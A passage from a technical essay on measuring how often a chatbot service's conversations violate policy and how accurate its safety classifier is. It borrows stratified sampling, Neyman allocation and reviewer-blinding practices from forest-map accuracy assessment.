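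YouTube had the same problem. Simple random samples of videos usually contained no violations of the rarer policies, according to Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*. Liu's rule of thumb is that a sample needs about 100 violations to estimate prevalence to within 20% of its true value. A simple random sample of the example service's traffic would need about 35,000 labels to find that many. It would need about 96,000 if only 1 in 1,000 conversations were a violation, by Wei and colleagues' calculation.

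The error depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the share of traffic that reviewers read. A service with ten times the traffic and the same violation rate would therefore also need about 35,000 labels. Tyukavina and colleagues call it a common misconception that a bigger population needs a bigger sample.

### Strata from the classifier's own output

Stratified sampling gives more precise estimates from the same number of labels. The assessor divides the population into non-overlapping strata, such as the three groups on the example service, draws a separate random sample from each, and adds up the estimates.

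In a simple random sample, the number of flagged conversations varies by chance, and the estimate varies with it. Stratification removes this source of error because the service knows that it flagged exactly 20,000. It also lets the assessor sample some groups much more heavily than others. The more alike the conversations in a stratum are, the fewer labels it needs. If all flagged conversations were violations and all others were harmless, one label from each group would be enough. Kumar and Raj use this extreme case in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) to explain why strata based only on a classifier's output can work well.

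A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because reviewers still decide what is a violation. If the example classifier had assigned conversations to the three groups at random, the violation rate would be about 0.289% in every group, and the estimate would still average 28,900 violations over repeated samples. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, would be about 8,300 violations, compared with 3,840 for the real strata. A simple random sample of 5,000 has a standard error of 7,590. Stratifying by a useless classifier would therefore be slightly worse than not stratifying, because a fifth of the labels would go to two groups that hold 2% of the traffic and have the same violation rate as the rest.

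Dobi and colleagues tested this for Pinterest's weighted sampling by simulating an out-of-date risk model. They made its scores worse at separating violations from harmless content and left everything else unchanged. The confidence intervals became 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with severely degraded ones, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

The strata can also come from a different classifier. This is useful when the system under test gives only a yes or no, like Wei and colleagues' keyword filter, because the assessor can sort the unflagged material by another model's scores.

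### Neyman's formula

The assessor still has to divide the 5,000 labels among the strata. The standard answer is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published on it in 1934. It minimises the standard error of the estimated total for a given number of labels:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)) / Σ *N*ₖ√(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ))

Here *n* is the total number of labels, *n*ₕ the number for stratum *h*, *N*ₕ the number of conversations in that stratum and *p*ₕ its violation rate. The sum in the denominator runs over all strata. The square root is the standard deviation of the labels within the stratum, which is largest when half the conversations are violations and zero when all or none are. A stratum therefore gets more labels if it is larger or if its violation rate is closer to one half.

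| Stratum | Conversations | Violation rate | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Conversations × root | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 75% | 0.433 | 8,660 | 162 |
| Near-miss | 180,000 | 5% | 0.218 | 39,230 | 735 |
| Clearly harmless | 9,800,000 | 0.05% | 0.022 | 219,080 | 4,103 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | | 266,970 | 5,000 |

The clearly harmless stratum gets 82% of the labels, even though reviewers will find almost no violations there. It is so large that a small error in its estimated violation rate changes the estimated total by thousands. Its share of the labels is still below its 98% share of the traffic.

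Neyman allocation is the best choice only for the estimate whose variance it minimises, here the total number of violations. Stehman (2012), in *Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling*, compared allocations for maps with two classes, change and no change. Neyman allocation was preferable for estimating the area of change, but equal numbers in each stratum worked well for estimating precision. The same conflict arises in the example service.

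| Allocation | Flagged | Near-miss | Clearly harmless | Standard error of total violations | Standard error of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 90 | about 4,900 | 7,590 | about 14 points |
| Proportional to stratum size | 10 | 90 | 4,900 | 5,860 | 14 points |
| Equal | 1,667 | 1,667 | 1,666 | 5,460 | 1.1 points |
| Neyman | 162 | 735 | 4,103 | 3,780 | 3.4 points |
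| Chosen for the example | 400 | 600 | 4,000 | 3,840 | 2.2 points |

Compared with Neyman allocation, the service's choice reduces the standard error of precision by about a third and increases that of the total by less than 2%. Small departures from the optimum usually increase the standard error only slightly, so an assessor can round the numbers or favour a stratum for other reasons. A simple random sample would need about 19,500 labels, nearly four times as many, to match the chosen design's standard error for the total, and therefore for prevalence.

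Tyukavina and colleagues suggest at least 50 labels per stratum as a rule of thumb, and 75 to 150 if the main goal is to estimate precision. With 50 labels in the flagged stratum, the standard error of the example classifier's precision would be about 6 percentage points.

The same quantities give the number of labels needed to reach a target standard error. Tyukavina and colleagues note that agreements on deforestation often set a target of no more than 10% of the estimate. For the example service, that is 2,890 violations, which would take (266,970 / 2,890)², or about 8,500, labels. A simple random sample would need about 34,500.

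A service with several policies will get a different ideal allocation of labels for each. Tyukavina and colleagues give an example with two land-cover classes and three strata. One class needs 100, 200 and 500 labels, and the other needs 300, 150 and 700. Taking the larger number in each stratum gives 300, 200 and 700, which is enough for both classes but requires 1,200 labels. If the budget allows only 600, the mapper can halve all three numbers or give priority to one class. Tyukavina and colleagues regard such decisions as subjective and want mappers to report them.

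### Pilot samples and the danger of zero

Neyman's formula requires the violation rate in each stratum, which the assessor is trying to estimate. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample, such as 50 units per stratum, and using the resulting rates in the formula. The assessor then adds labels in the strata that have too few. If a pilot is impractical, as it can be when each label needs a field visit, the assessor can use rates from earlier work or an educated guess. Wrong planning values make the allocation less efficient, but the final estimate still comes from random samples.

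Kumar and Raj point out that a small pilot can give misleading rates and a poor allocation, while a large one divides most of the labelling budget equally among the strata before the formula is applied.

Rare classes create a more serious problem, because if a pilot finds no violations in a stratum, *p* is zero in the formula and the stratum gets no labels. This happened in an example from Tyukavina and colleagues on forest loss in Nepal. They divided the country into six strata, labelled 100 pixels in each, and calculated that they needed 1,366 labels in total to reduce the standard error to 10% of the estimate.

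| Stratum | Share of Nepal | Forest loss in pilot of 100 | Allocation with pilot rates | Allocation with 0.01% in place of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable non-forest | 46.5% | 1 | 580 | 571 |
| Core stable forest | 17.9% | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Mapped forest loss | 1.6% | 85 | 74 | 73 |
| Mapped forest gain | 2.5% | 10 | 95 | 93 |
| One-pixel buffer around loss and gain | 6.6% | 5 | 181 | 178 |
| Edge of stable forest | 24.9% | 2 | 437 | 430 |

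Without the pilot, an allocation of zero would have given 18% of the country no chance of selection, so the result would no longer have been a probability sample. The estimate would have rested on an unstated assumption that the core forest had no loss, which a pilot of 100 units can't establish. By one method that Tyukavina and colleagues cite, finding no loss in 100 units is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. Loss at that rate in the core forest would equal 14% of the estimated loss in the whole country. They therefore replace the zero with a small planning value, such as 0.01%, which gives the stratum 22 labels. The pilot had already supplied 100, so they kept those and added labels only in three other strata.

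The pilot found only one pixel of forest loss in the stable non-forest stratum, which covers almost half of the country. Because of that pixel, the formula assigned the stratum 571 labels. If the pilot had missed it, the formula would have assigned none.

The example service would very probably run into this. At a rate of 2 in 4,000, a pilot of 100 clearly harmless conversations has a 95% chance of finding no violations. If the service then left the stratum out, it would miss about 4,900 violations, more than a third of those the classifier failed to flag, and would overstate recall. Keeping only the 100 pilot labels would be little better. The estimate would be unbiased but too variable to be useful in any particular week. It would usually be about 24,000 violations, but a single violation found in the pilot would add 98,000.

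Wei and colleagues avoid planning rates of zero by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot results. These additions affect only the allocation, not the estimate. In the example service's clearly harmless stratum, a pilot of 100 with no violations would give a planning rate of 1 in 102, about twenty times the true rate. The stratum would then get about 4,700 of the 5,000 labels, more than it needs, and the standard error of the total would be about 4,300, not far above the best possible 3,780. Overestimating the rate in the largest stratum therefore reduces efficiency somewhat, but a planning rate of zero can ruin the measurement.

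With more strata, each gets fewer pilot labels, so zeros are more likely. Liu cites textbook advice that five to ten strata are usually enough, and recommends merging strata in which reviewers have found no violations. Coarse strata also make results from different periods easier to combine, because fewer items change strata when the company retrains its classifier.

### The mapper's buffer and the near-miss stratum

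*Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) describes a problem with large strata that is common in tropical countries, where intact forest covers most of the map and mapped deforestation covers very little. A sample point in the intact forest that turns out to be deforested represents a huge area, so a few such points can dominate the estimate.

In the Nepal pilot, the one sampled pixel of forest loss in the stable non-forest stratum represented about 156,000 pixels, more than a quarter as many as the whole mapped-loss stratum contains. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimated forest loss. Some countries receive payments for reducing deforestation and have to show a statistically valid decline. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, warn that omission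 errors can make this impossible and so prevent payment.

The usual remedy is to split the large stratum. Omissions tend to occur close to mapped change, partly because boundary pixels contain a mixture of classes. Mappers therefore draw a buffer around the mapped change, make it a separate stratum and sample it heavily. An omission found in the buffer then represents a much smaller area. In the Nepal pilot, 5 of 100 pixels in the one-pixel buffer had lost forest, compared with 2 of 100 at the edge of the stable forest and none in its core.

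*Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* uses buffers between 300 metres and 2 kilometres wide, with the widest in countries that had few other sample points. Of 580 points in the buffers, 46 were tree crops that the map had missed. Correcting for all errors raised the estimated area of tree crops from 7.87 million hectares to 9.91 ± 2.08 million.

The near-miss stratum serves the same purpose for a safety classifier. Suppose the example service had only two strata, flagged and unflagged, and spent 4,600 labels on the unflagged one. Reviewers would find about 6 missed violations, each representing 2,170 conversations, and the standard error of the total would be about 5,500. Separating out the near misses reduces the standard error to 3,840, which would otherwise take about twice as many labels. The standard error falls because 9,000 of the 13,900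 missed violations are in a stratum of only 180,000 conversations, where each violation reviewers find represents 300 conversations.

Some mappers have replaced distance with a measure closer to a classifier's score. A conference abstract, *Improved area estimation technique based on the stratification of forest*, describes spatial buffers as useful but not always successful. It proposes a "statistical buffer stratum", which groups places by the estimated probability that their forest changed, whether or not they are near mapped change. A near-miss stratum applies the same idea to conversations.

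But a buffer on the ground is based on a fact about the world, such as the tendency of clearings to spread from existing ones, while a near-miss stratum depends on the classifier's own scores for how closely conversations resemble violations. A new kind of misuse, or one in a language the classifier handles badly, may score very low and be grouped with the clearly harmless conversations. People who deliberately evade the classifier are trying to get those low scores, whereas a deforested patch stays in place when mappers start sampling the buffer.

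The near-miss stratum can therefore reduce the number of labels needed in the clearly harmless stratum, but that stratum still needs some. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the total comes from the 2 violations reviewers found among the clearly harmless conversations.

Olofsson points out that any information about where omissions are likely can define a stratum. For instance, a service could create a stratum for unflagged conversations from accounts that had another conversation flagged that week. This stratum may be closer to the mapper's buffer than a score band is, since it doesn't depend on the missed conversation's own score. Suppose 100,000 of the clearly harmless conversations came from such accounts and contained half of that stratum's violations. Making them a fourth stratum would reduce the number of labels needed for a given standard error by about a third. If these accounts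 turned out to be no worse than others, the estimate would still be unbiased.

### How many labels stratification saves

The savings on the example service depend on its invented violation rates, but Wei and colleagues measured the savings on real comments with known labels. Their keyword filter had 95% accuracy and 33% recall, and 4.1% of the comments it passed were toxic. They aimed to estimate that rate to within 20% using as few labels as possible. They trained separate models to score the comments the filter passed, divided the comments into eight equal-sized bins by score, and labelled a pilot sample of 50 per bin before allocating the remaining labels by Neyman's formula.

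| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2,247 |
| Strata from a simple model that uses single words | 1,242 |
| Strata from RoBERTa, a language model | 940 |
| RoBERTa with ideal bins and allocation | 353 |

Even the simple model saved 45% of the labels, and RoBERTa saved 58%. The ideal version is impossible because choosing its bins and allocation requires knowing all the labels in advance, but it shows how much an assessor loses by having to guess. The pilot used 400 labels. With more bins it would have used more, and some of the extra labels would have gone to bins that didn't need them. For rarer kinds of toxic comment, however, larger pilots helped because small ones gave poor estimates of the variation within each bin.

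Wei and colleagues then applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022. They labelled 400 comments from each, but trained the scoring model on a seventh community, so the comments it scored differed somewhat from its training data. They estimated that stratification would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the community. The smaller saving is expected because the model was less suited to the comments.

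They also estimated the share of attacks that moderators had removed, which ranged from 10% in a politics community to 84% in a legal advice community. These are upper limits, because the team could not see the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. The legal advice figure is particularly doubtful because moderators there also remove many off-topic comments.

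The confidence intervals in the Reddit study are much too narrow. For the legal advice community, Wei and colleagues report that between 1.25% and 1.75% of visible comments were attacks. The central estimate of 1.5% corresponds to 6 attacks among 400 labelled comments. Even if all six were in the same bin, which would give the smallest possible error, the interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.6%. A trained annotator could label about 600 comments an hour, which is good evidence that the method is practical, but the study's figures for individual communities are rough.

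Studies of other classifiers have found savings that vary even more. Kumar and Raj reduced the variance of estimated accuracy by over 65% in several cases. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier on several datasets. Stratification saved no labels on one dataset, but on another it needed only about a tenth as many as a simple random sample to reach the same precision. It worked best when the scores predicted the classifier's errors well.

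Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation only sometimes improved on allocating labels in proportion to stratum size, and they consider proportional allocation a reliable default. That default is better suited to estimating an image classifier's overall accuracy than to estimating rare misuse. On the example service, proportional allocation would put only 10 labels in the flagged stratum, and the standard error of the total would be 55% higher than with Neyman allocation.

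### Weighting each item by its score

An assessor can also skip the strata and give each item its own chance of selection based on its score, as Pinterest does and YouTube has done. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Liu observes that the ideal sample would contain only violations, which is impossible because the sample is meant to find them. The next best option is to base selection on *g*, the share of videos with a given score that are violations.

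Let *p* be a video's share of the population (or of views, if the company is measuring views) and *q* its chance of being the next one drawn. The part of the variance that depends on *q* is the sum of *g* × *p*² / *q* over all videos. Raising *q* for one video reduces its term but leaves less for the others, because the chances must add up to 1. The sum is smallest when the same small increase in *q* would reduce every video's term equally, which happens when *g* × *p*² / *q*² is the same for all videos, so *q* must be proportional to *p* × √*g*.

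A video that is 100 times as likely to be a violation should therefore be only 10 times as likely to enter the sample. Neyman's formula gives almost the same answer on the example service, where near misses are 100 times as likely to be violations as clearly harmless conversations and are sampled at 9.8 times the rate. The two rules differ when violations are common, because Liu's square root keeps rising with *g* while Neyman's peaks at one half, since a group that consists almost entirely of violations needs few labels. Liu shows that Neyman's version is best if the analyst calculates a rate for each score group and weights it by the group's known size.

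Both rules require a real probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers often train a classifier on data with far more violations than real traffic, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a much lower violation rate. Liu therefore estimates *g* from earlier labelled samples, either by grouping scores into buckets or by fitting a smooth curve. A bucket in which reviewers have never found a violation gets a *g* of zero and no further samples, like Nepal's core forest. Estimates from earlier samples may also be wrong for current traffic, since people who break the platform's rules can switch to videos that the classifier scores low.

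As a safeguard, Liu mixes score-based sampling with ordinary random sampling. A fraction λ of the sample, between 0.1 and 0.5, is drawn at random from the whole population, and the rest is drawn according to the scores. If the example service set λ to 0.2, it would draw 1,000 of its 5,000 labels at random from all traffic, and about 980 of them would fall in the clearly harmless stratum regardless of the scores. The mixture also limits the weight of any one conversation. In a simple random sample of 5,000, each conversation would represent 2,000, and with λ at 0.2 none can represent more than 10,000. At YouTube, score-based sampling more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the confidence interval over 30% narrower. A simple random sample would need about twice as many labels to produce an interval that narrow.

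Pinterest's gains in the number of violations found were even larger. Over a year of daily samples, Dobi and colleagues compared weights based on views alone with weights that multiply views by a risk score. The risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas.

But finding more violations doesn't always improve the estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated a platform with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000. They raised the risk score to different powers to see how strongly the weights should favour risky items.

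| Power of the risk score | Share of violations in the sample | Width of the confidence interval, relative to power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

With a power of 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, ten times their share with a power of 1. But the interval was nearly three times as wide, and wider than with no risk score at all. The fourth power turns a threefold difference in scores into an 81-fold difference in weight, so low-scoring items rarely enter the sample, and each one that does represents a very large number of views. By a standard measure of how uneven the weights are, the 10,000 labels were equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones.

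A power of 2 made the interval about 15% narrower than a power of 1, but left little margin before the weights became too uneven. Dobi and colleagues use a power of 1 in production. For a new policy, they recommend running both the views-only and risk-weighted versions for a few days, then choosing the smallest power that finds enough violations.

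## Assigning the reference labels

Once the service has drawn its 5,000 conversations, reviewers decide which of them break the policy, following rules set by the response design. A bigger sample can't make up for bad rules because, as Tyukavina and colleagues warn, extra units with poor reference labels only bring the estimate closer to the wrong number.

Mappers look for better evidence than the algorithm had, such as sharper images, images from more dates or a field visit. Interpreters then follow a manual with definitions of typical cases and rules for uncertain ones. In many projects, several interpreters label the same place independently, without seeing the map's label. A safety reviewer has more context, more time and better instructions than the classifier.

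### What reviewers label and how much they see

Tyukavina and colleagues distinguish three units that are easy to confuse.

| Unit | On a map | On the example service |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling unit: what the random draw selects | A pixel, or a block of 5 × 5 pixels | A conversation |
| Assessment unit: what receives a label | A pixel | A conversation, or each message if the classifier judges messages |
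| Spatial support unit: the area that counts towards the label | The pixel alone, or a wider area around it | The messages that count towards the label |

The definitions of a map's classes determine the support unit. If the mapmaker has removed patches of forest below a certain size, an interpreter has to look beyond the pixel to see whether its trees belong to a large enough patch. If the map has no minimum patch size, the interpreter can use the surroundings for orientation but should label only what is in the pixel.

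The policy should settle the same question for conversations. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from the gaming platform into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, because the same message can be harmless or part of an attempt to groom a child, depending on the messages around it. Fixed blocks are easy to handle, but they can separate a message from an earlier one that explains it.

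Reviewers should normally read the whole conversation, even if the classifier saw only the last few messages. A classifier that goes wrong for lack of context has still made an error, and a reviewer with the same narrow view would probably repeat it. Whether reviewers should also read messages sent after the classifier's decision depends on what the company wants to measure, and the assessor has to settle this before labelling starts. Suppose the classifier passes a conversation at the fifth message, and in the ninth the user reveals a plan to hurt someone. This is a miss if the company wants to know how much misuse the classifier catches. If it wants to know whether the classifier judged correctly on the evidence available at the time, reviewers should stop reading at the fifth message.

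Reviewers also need a limit on how much they infer. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers spoken dialogues, instructed raters to consider every turn but not to guess at missing information.

### Turning the policy into decision rules

A policy such as "Do not help with building weapons" is too vague to produce consistent labels. Mappers have the same difficulty with "forest", so they define it with a rule such as tree cover above 70%. Pixels close to 70% remain hard to label, but interpreters know what to estimate. Safety datasets often lack such rules. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) notes that two popular datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide only "safe" and "unsafe" labels without detailed guidelines.

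The labeling rules should separate the request from the response. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, the request may violate the policy while the response doesn't. A flag on this exchange would then be correct for a classifier meant to catch violating requests, but a false positive for one meant to catch harmful responses.

Narrow questions also help raters agree. VERA-MH, an evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, has raters fill in a form with 30 specific items. One criterion is whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. The most serious failing on a dimension determines that dimension's rating. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes a rise in agreement partly to narrower questions and a flow structure.

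A pilot can reveal misunderstandings before they affect the real sample. In a pilot of 20 examples for *PAM* (2025), raters confused a response's general quality with its compliance with the policy, and marked responses down for badly worded user prompts. The reported agreement figures should exclude examples used to train reviewers, as they did in *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), because the reviewers have already discussed them.

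### Borderline, dual-use and overlapping cases

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same help could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) illustrates this with sets of prompts that share an underlying task and differ only in whether the intent is benign, ambiguous, or malicious.

OpenAI records intent separately from the violation. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a model classifies each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. A prompt counts as malicious only if the user states or strongly implies a harmful purpose. The model then grades the response as safe or unsafe, with no option for borderline cases. OpenAI concedes that intent can be subjective and gives the example "exploit this buffer overflow" (a request to take advantage of a software flaw).

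A yes-or-no grade suits an error matrix, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. Mappers can keep this information by recording the interpreter's second choice as an alternate label, along with a confidence flag. *IndicSafe* (2026) let its 18 bilingual annotators choose "ambiguous" and explain why, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. The example service could record a main label, an alternate, a confidence level and whether the request was dual-use. It could then reverse the low-confidence labels and recalculate its results to see how much they change.

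Tyukavina and colleagues rule out dropping low-confidence units and using the alternate label to turn disagreements with the map into matches. Either practice would tend to make the classifier look better. Dropping low-confidence units would be especially damaging in the near-miss stratum, where they are probably most common.

Labelers also need a rule for overlapping categories. Mappers try to define classes that exclude one another, but a threat can also be harassment. Suppose 30 of the 300 correctly flagged conversations violated a different policy from the one the classifier named. Precision would be 75% for finding some violation and 67.5% for naming the right one. The cleanest solution is to ask a separate yes-or-no question for each policy and make a separate error matrix for each.

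Some studies use a more lenient rule. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tests a system that detects policy violations by AI agents. The paper counted a match if the system named any one of the policies that at least two of three language models had marked. The system matched in 17 of 20 cases with one underlying model and in 27 of 29 with another. A stricter rule could have given lower figures.

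### Why reviewers must not see the flag

A reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged a conversation may look harder for a violation, or defer to the classifier in a close case. Either would make the labels agree with the classifier more often than they should. Mappers therefore hide the map's label from interpreters. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), three experts likewise labelled 1,315 anonymised user messages by intent without seeing the automatic labels.

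Other studies show reviewers the model's answer. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two researchers reviewed 1,874 flagged GitHub conversations alongside a model's prediction and its explanation. They changed 169 labels, or 9%. This is a sensible way to clean up a dataset, but it doesn't show how many of the other 91% they would have labelled the same way without seeing the prediction. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), an annotator labelled 2,123 conversations with AI companions, then revised the labels using model predictions as a reference. Models may score well against the revised labels partly because they, or similar models, influenced those labels.

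The example service should also shuffle all 5,000 conversations into one queue. If reviewers received the 400 flagged conversations as a separate batch, they would soon guess that these had been flagged. In a batch from the clearly harmless stratum, reviewers might stop paying attention, because only 1 conversation in 2,000 would be a violation, compared with about 1 in 15 in the mixed queue. Reviewers also shouldn't know how the sample was divided. Stehman and Foody worry that interpreters who know there are 50 pixels from each class may, perhaps unconsciously, assign about 50 labels to each class.

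A suspended account, a notice that the service blocked a message, or the name of a review queue would also reveal the flag. If the classifier judges only requests, the service could hide the model's last reply in every conversation, so that blocked conversations don't stand out for lacking one.

Blinding can end once the labels are final, so that an analyst can find out why the classifier made its mistakes. But if reviewers then reconsider only the labels that disagree with the classifier, they will correct labeling errors that lowered its score and leave those that raised it.

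### Why the classifier's own model should not supply the labels

If the model behind the classifier also assigned the reference labels under the same instructions, it would mostly agree with itself, and precision and recall would both look excellent. A related model poses the same problem less obviously, because it may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Tyukavina and colleagues advise against automated reference labels for maps.

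Models can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In the agent study, a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) agreed with the human labels on 24 of 30 runs from one benchmark, but found only one of the five violations that people had found in those runs. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one judge model run with three different prompts gave the same label all three times for 75% of outputs. A human rater agreed with the final automated label on 72 of 105 responses (69%).

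Models do better on narrow questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators judged whether responses contained one specified type of violation. A model agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Models can therefore do much of the labelling if people also label a random subsample to correct for the models' errors. But a model that agrees well with people on average may still make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

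The CEOS protocol grades independence from one to three stars. A company testing a safety classifier would get one star for using labels set aside from a training set that was itself a random sample. It would get two for using a new sample and blinded reviewers, and three if a separate organisation also did the assessment. Stehman and Foody are less strict about who does the labelling, since the team that made a map often has the most expertise and the strongest incentive to interpret it well. Blinding matters more than who employs the reviewers, though outsiders would more easily trust a three-star result.

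### How often trained reviewers agree

Even experts often disagree about what a satellite image shows. Tyukavina and colleagues cite one study in which experts disagreed on about 30% of cases, and another in which overall agreement was 88% but ranged from 94% for water to 46% for disturbed land. Agreement was generally lower for the rarer classes.

When violations are rare, the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 conversations, each finds 20 violations, and only 5 are the same. They agree on 97% of the conversations, but on only 5 of the 35 that either considered a violation. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example, kappa is 0.23. (Mappers discourage using kappa to measure a map's accuracy, but here neither reviewer is the standard for the other.) In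 *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam for over 97% of posts, but kappa averaged 0.25. Kappa was 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral.

Two studies of mental health conversations found very different levels of agreement among clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used the VERA-MH form to rate 90 simulated conversations. Three of them rated each conversation on five dimensions, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They were unanimous on 75% of the ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented prompts on eight five-point scales, after a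 90-minute training session. Reliability on the eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Of the ten types of risk, responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, and responses about attention-deficit disorder were the least disputed.

The psychiatrists agreed least about whether responses made the limits of AI clear. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5, because they seldom reminded the user explicitly that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. That may be true of what makes a good response, but a company labelling violations of its own policy has an easier task, because it can write down whether an explicit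 reminder is required. The psychiatrists could then apply the policy in the same way even if they disagreed about it.

The contrast between the two studies suggests but doesn't prove that specific items help. Bentley and colleagues also gave their clinicians feedback after every 30 conversations, and all six worked for the same company, while Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. Some of the agreement in the first study was automatic, because a "not relevant" rating on the first dimension determined the ratings on the other four.

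Disagreement over labels tends to be greatest near the line between allowed and forbidden content. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators per item were given the relevant rule and judged whether the item broke it. They matched a model's labels 88% of the time on simple queries but 73% on responses written to fall near the boundary. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had two people label several sets of Bluesky posts. They disagreed on 163 posts that Bluesky had moderated, 120 that it had nearly moderated and none in a set of safe posts. The example service should therefore expect many disputes in its flagged and near-miss strata.

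Mappers often have interpreters label independently, then discuss their disagreements to reach a consensus. The Bluesky annotators did this for a random set of posts. Discussion resolved 21 of their 31 disagreements, and a third annotator decided the other 10. The annotators also improved their guidelines during this process. If a rule changes during labelling, reviewers should recheck the earlier items it affects.

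If the service can't have two people review every conversation, it should choose a random subset for a second review. Rechecking only suspected violations would correct false alarms but not missed violations. Reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed conversations would also help. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderators, notes that treating unanimous and disputed cases alike could hide weaknesses.

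### When a conversation has no knowable label

Some disagreements persist because the conversation doesn't contain the answer. A criminal and a security tester may use identical words to ask how to exploit a software flaw. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, uses "label indeterminacy" for cases where some true labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in involves an unverifiable assumption or an arbitrary choice.

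One solution is to define violations by what reviewers can observe. A policy could prohibit giving working attack code to anyone who hasn't described an authorised test, whatever their real purpose. Every conversation then has a label in principle, but the accuracy figure measures how well the classifier applies that rule, not how well it identifies criminals.

If the policy depends on intent, reviewers need a "cannot be determined" option. *RuleSafe-VL* calibrated its annotators to give them consistent criteria for such cases, not to force them to agree. Suppose reviewers of the 400 flagged conversations found 280 violations, 80 harmless conversations and 40 that they couldn't determine. Precision would be between 70% and 80%. Without that option, they might have split the 40 evenly and reported 75%, hiding the uncertainty. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, because the undetermined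 share would stay about the same. Recall is even more sensitive. One undetermined conversation in the clearly harmless sample, in addition to the two violations, would leave recall between 48% and 52%.

Forcing raters to pick one answer can also lead a company to choose the wrong system. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge selected by a common method, which relies on one forced answer per rater, performed 34% worse than the judge selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They recommend letting raters choose "maybe", or select every answer they find reasonable.

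### Missing verdicts

Reviews take time, so some sampled conversations will have no label when the company calculates its results. Liu describes two ways missing labels bias the estimate at YouTube.

The more serious problem arises when the chance of a missing verdict depends on the label. If violations need extra checks, they take longer to confirm, and an early calculation undercounts them. Suppose one of the two violations in the example's clearly harmless sample is still awaiting a second opinion. Reviewers have labelled 4,999 of the 5,000 conversations, but the estimated total number of violations falls from 28,900 to about 26,450, and estimated recall rises from 52% to 57%. No formula can correct this without the missing labels. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

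The bias is easier to fix when the chance that a verdict is missing depends only on the classifier's score. Platforms often review high-scoring items first to remove harmful material quickly, which leaves low-scoring items unfinished. Suppose reviewers have finished the flagged and near-miss samples but only 2,000 of the 4,000 clearly harmless conversations, and found one violation among those 2,000. The original weights give 15,000 + 9,000 + 2,450 = 26,450 violations, which is too low. Multiplying this total by 5,000/3,000, because only 3,000 of the 5,000 reviews are complete, gives about 44,000. That is far too high, because the missing reviews are all from the stratum with the fewest violations. Calculating a rate within each stratum corrects the estimate. One violation in 2,000 implies 4,900 in the clearly harmless stratum, and the total is again 28,900.

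This works if, within a stratum, violations are no more likely to be missing than harmless conversations. Liu considers it the more robust method even when that assumption fails.

### Privacy and reviewer welfare

Privacy rules affect the labels as well as the sample. Removing names and other personal details protects users, but it can also remove evidence that labelers need, for example to tell whether a threat concerns a real person. This increases the number of conversations they can't label. Account history might settle some of these, but labelers would have to read many private conversations to label one.

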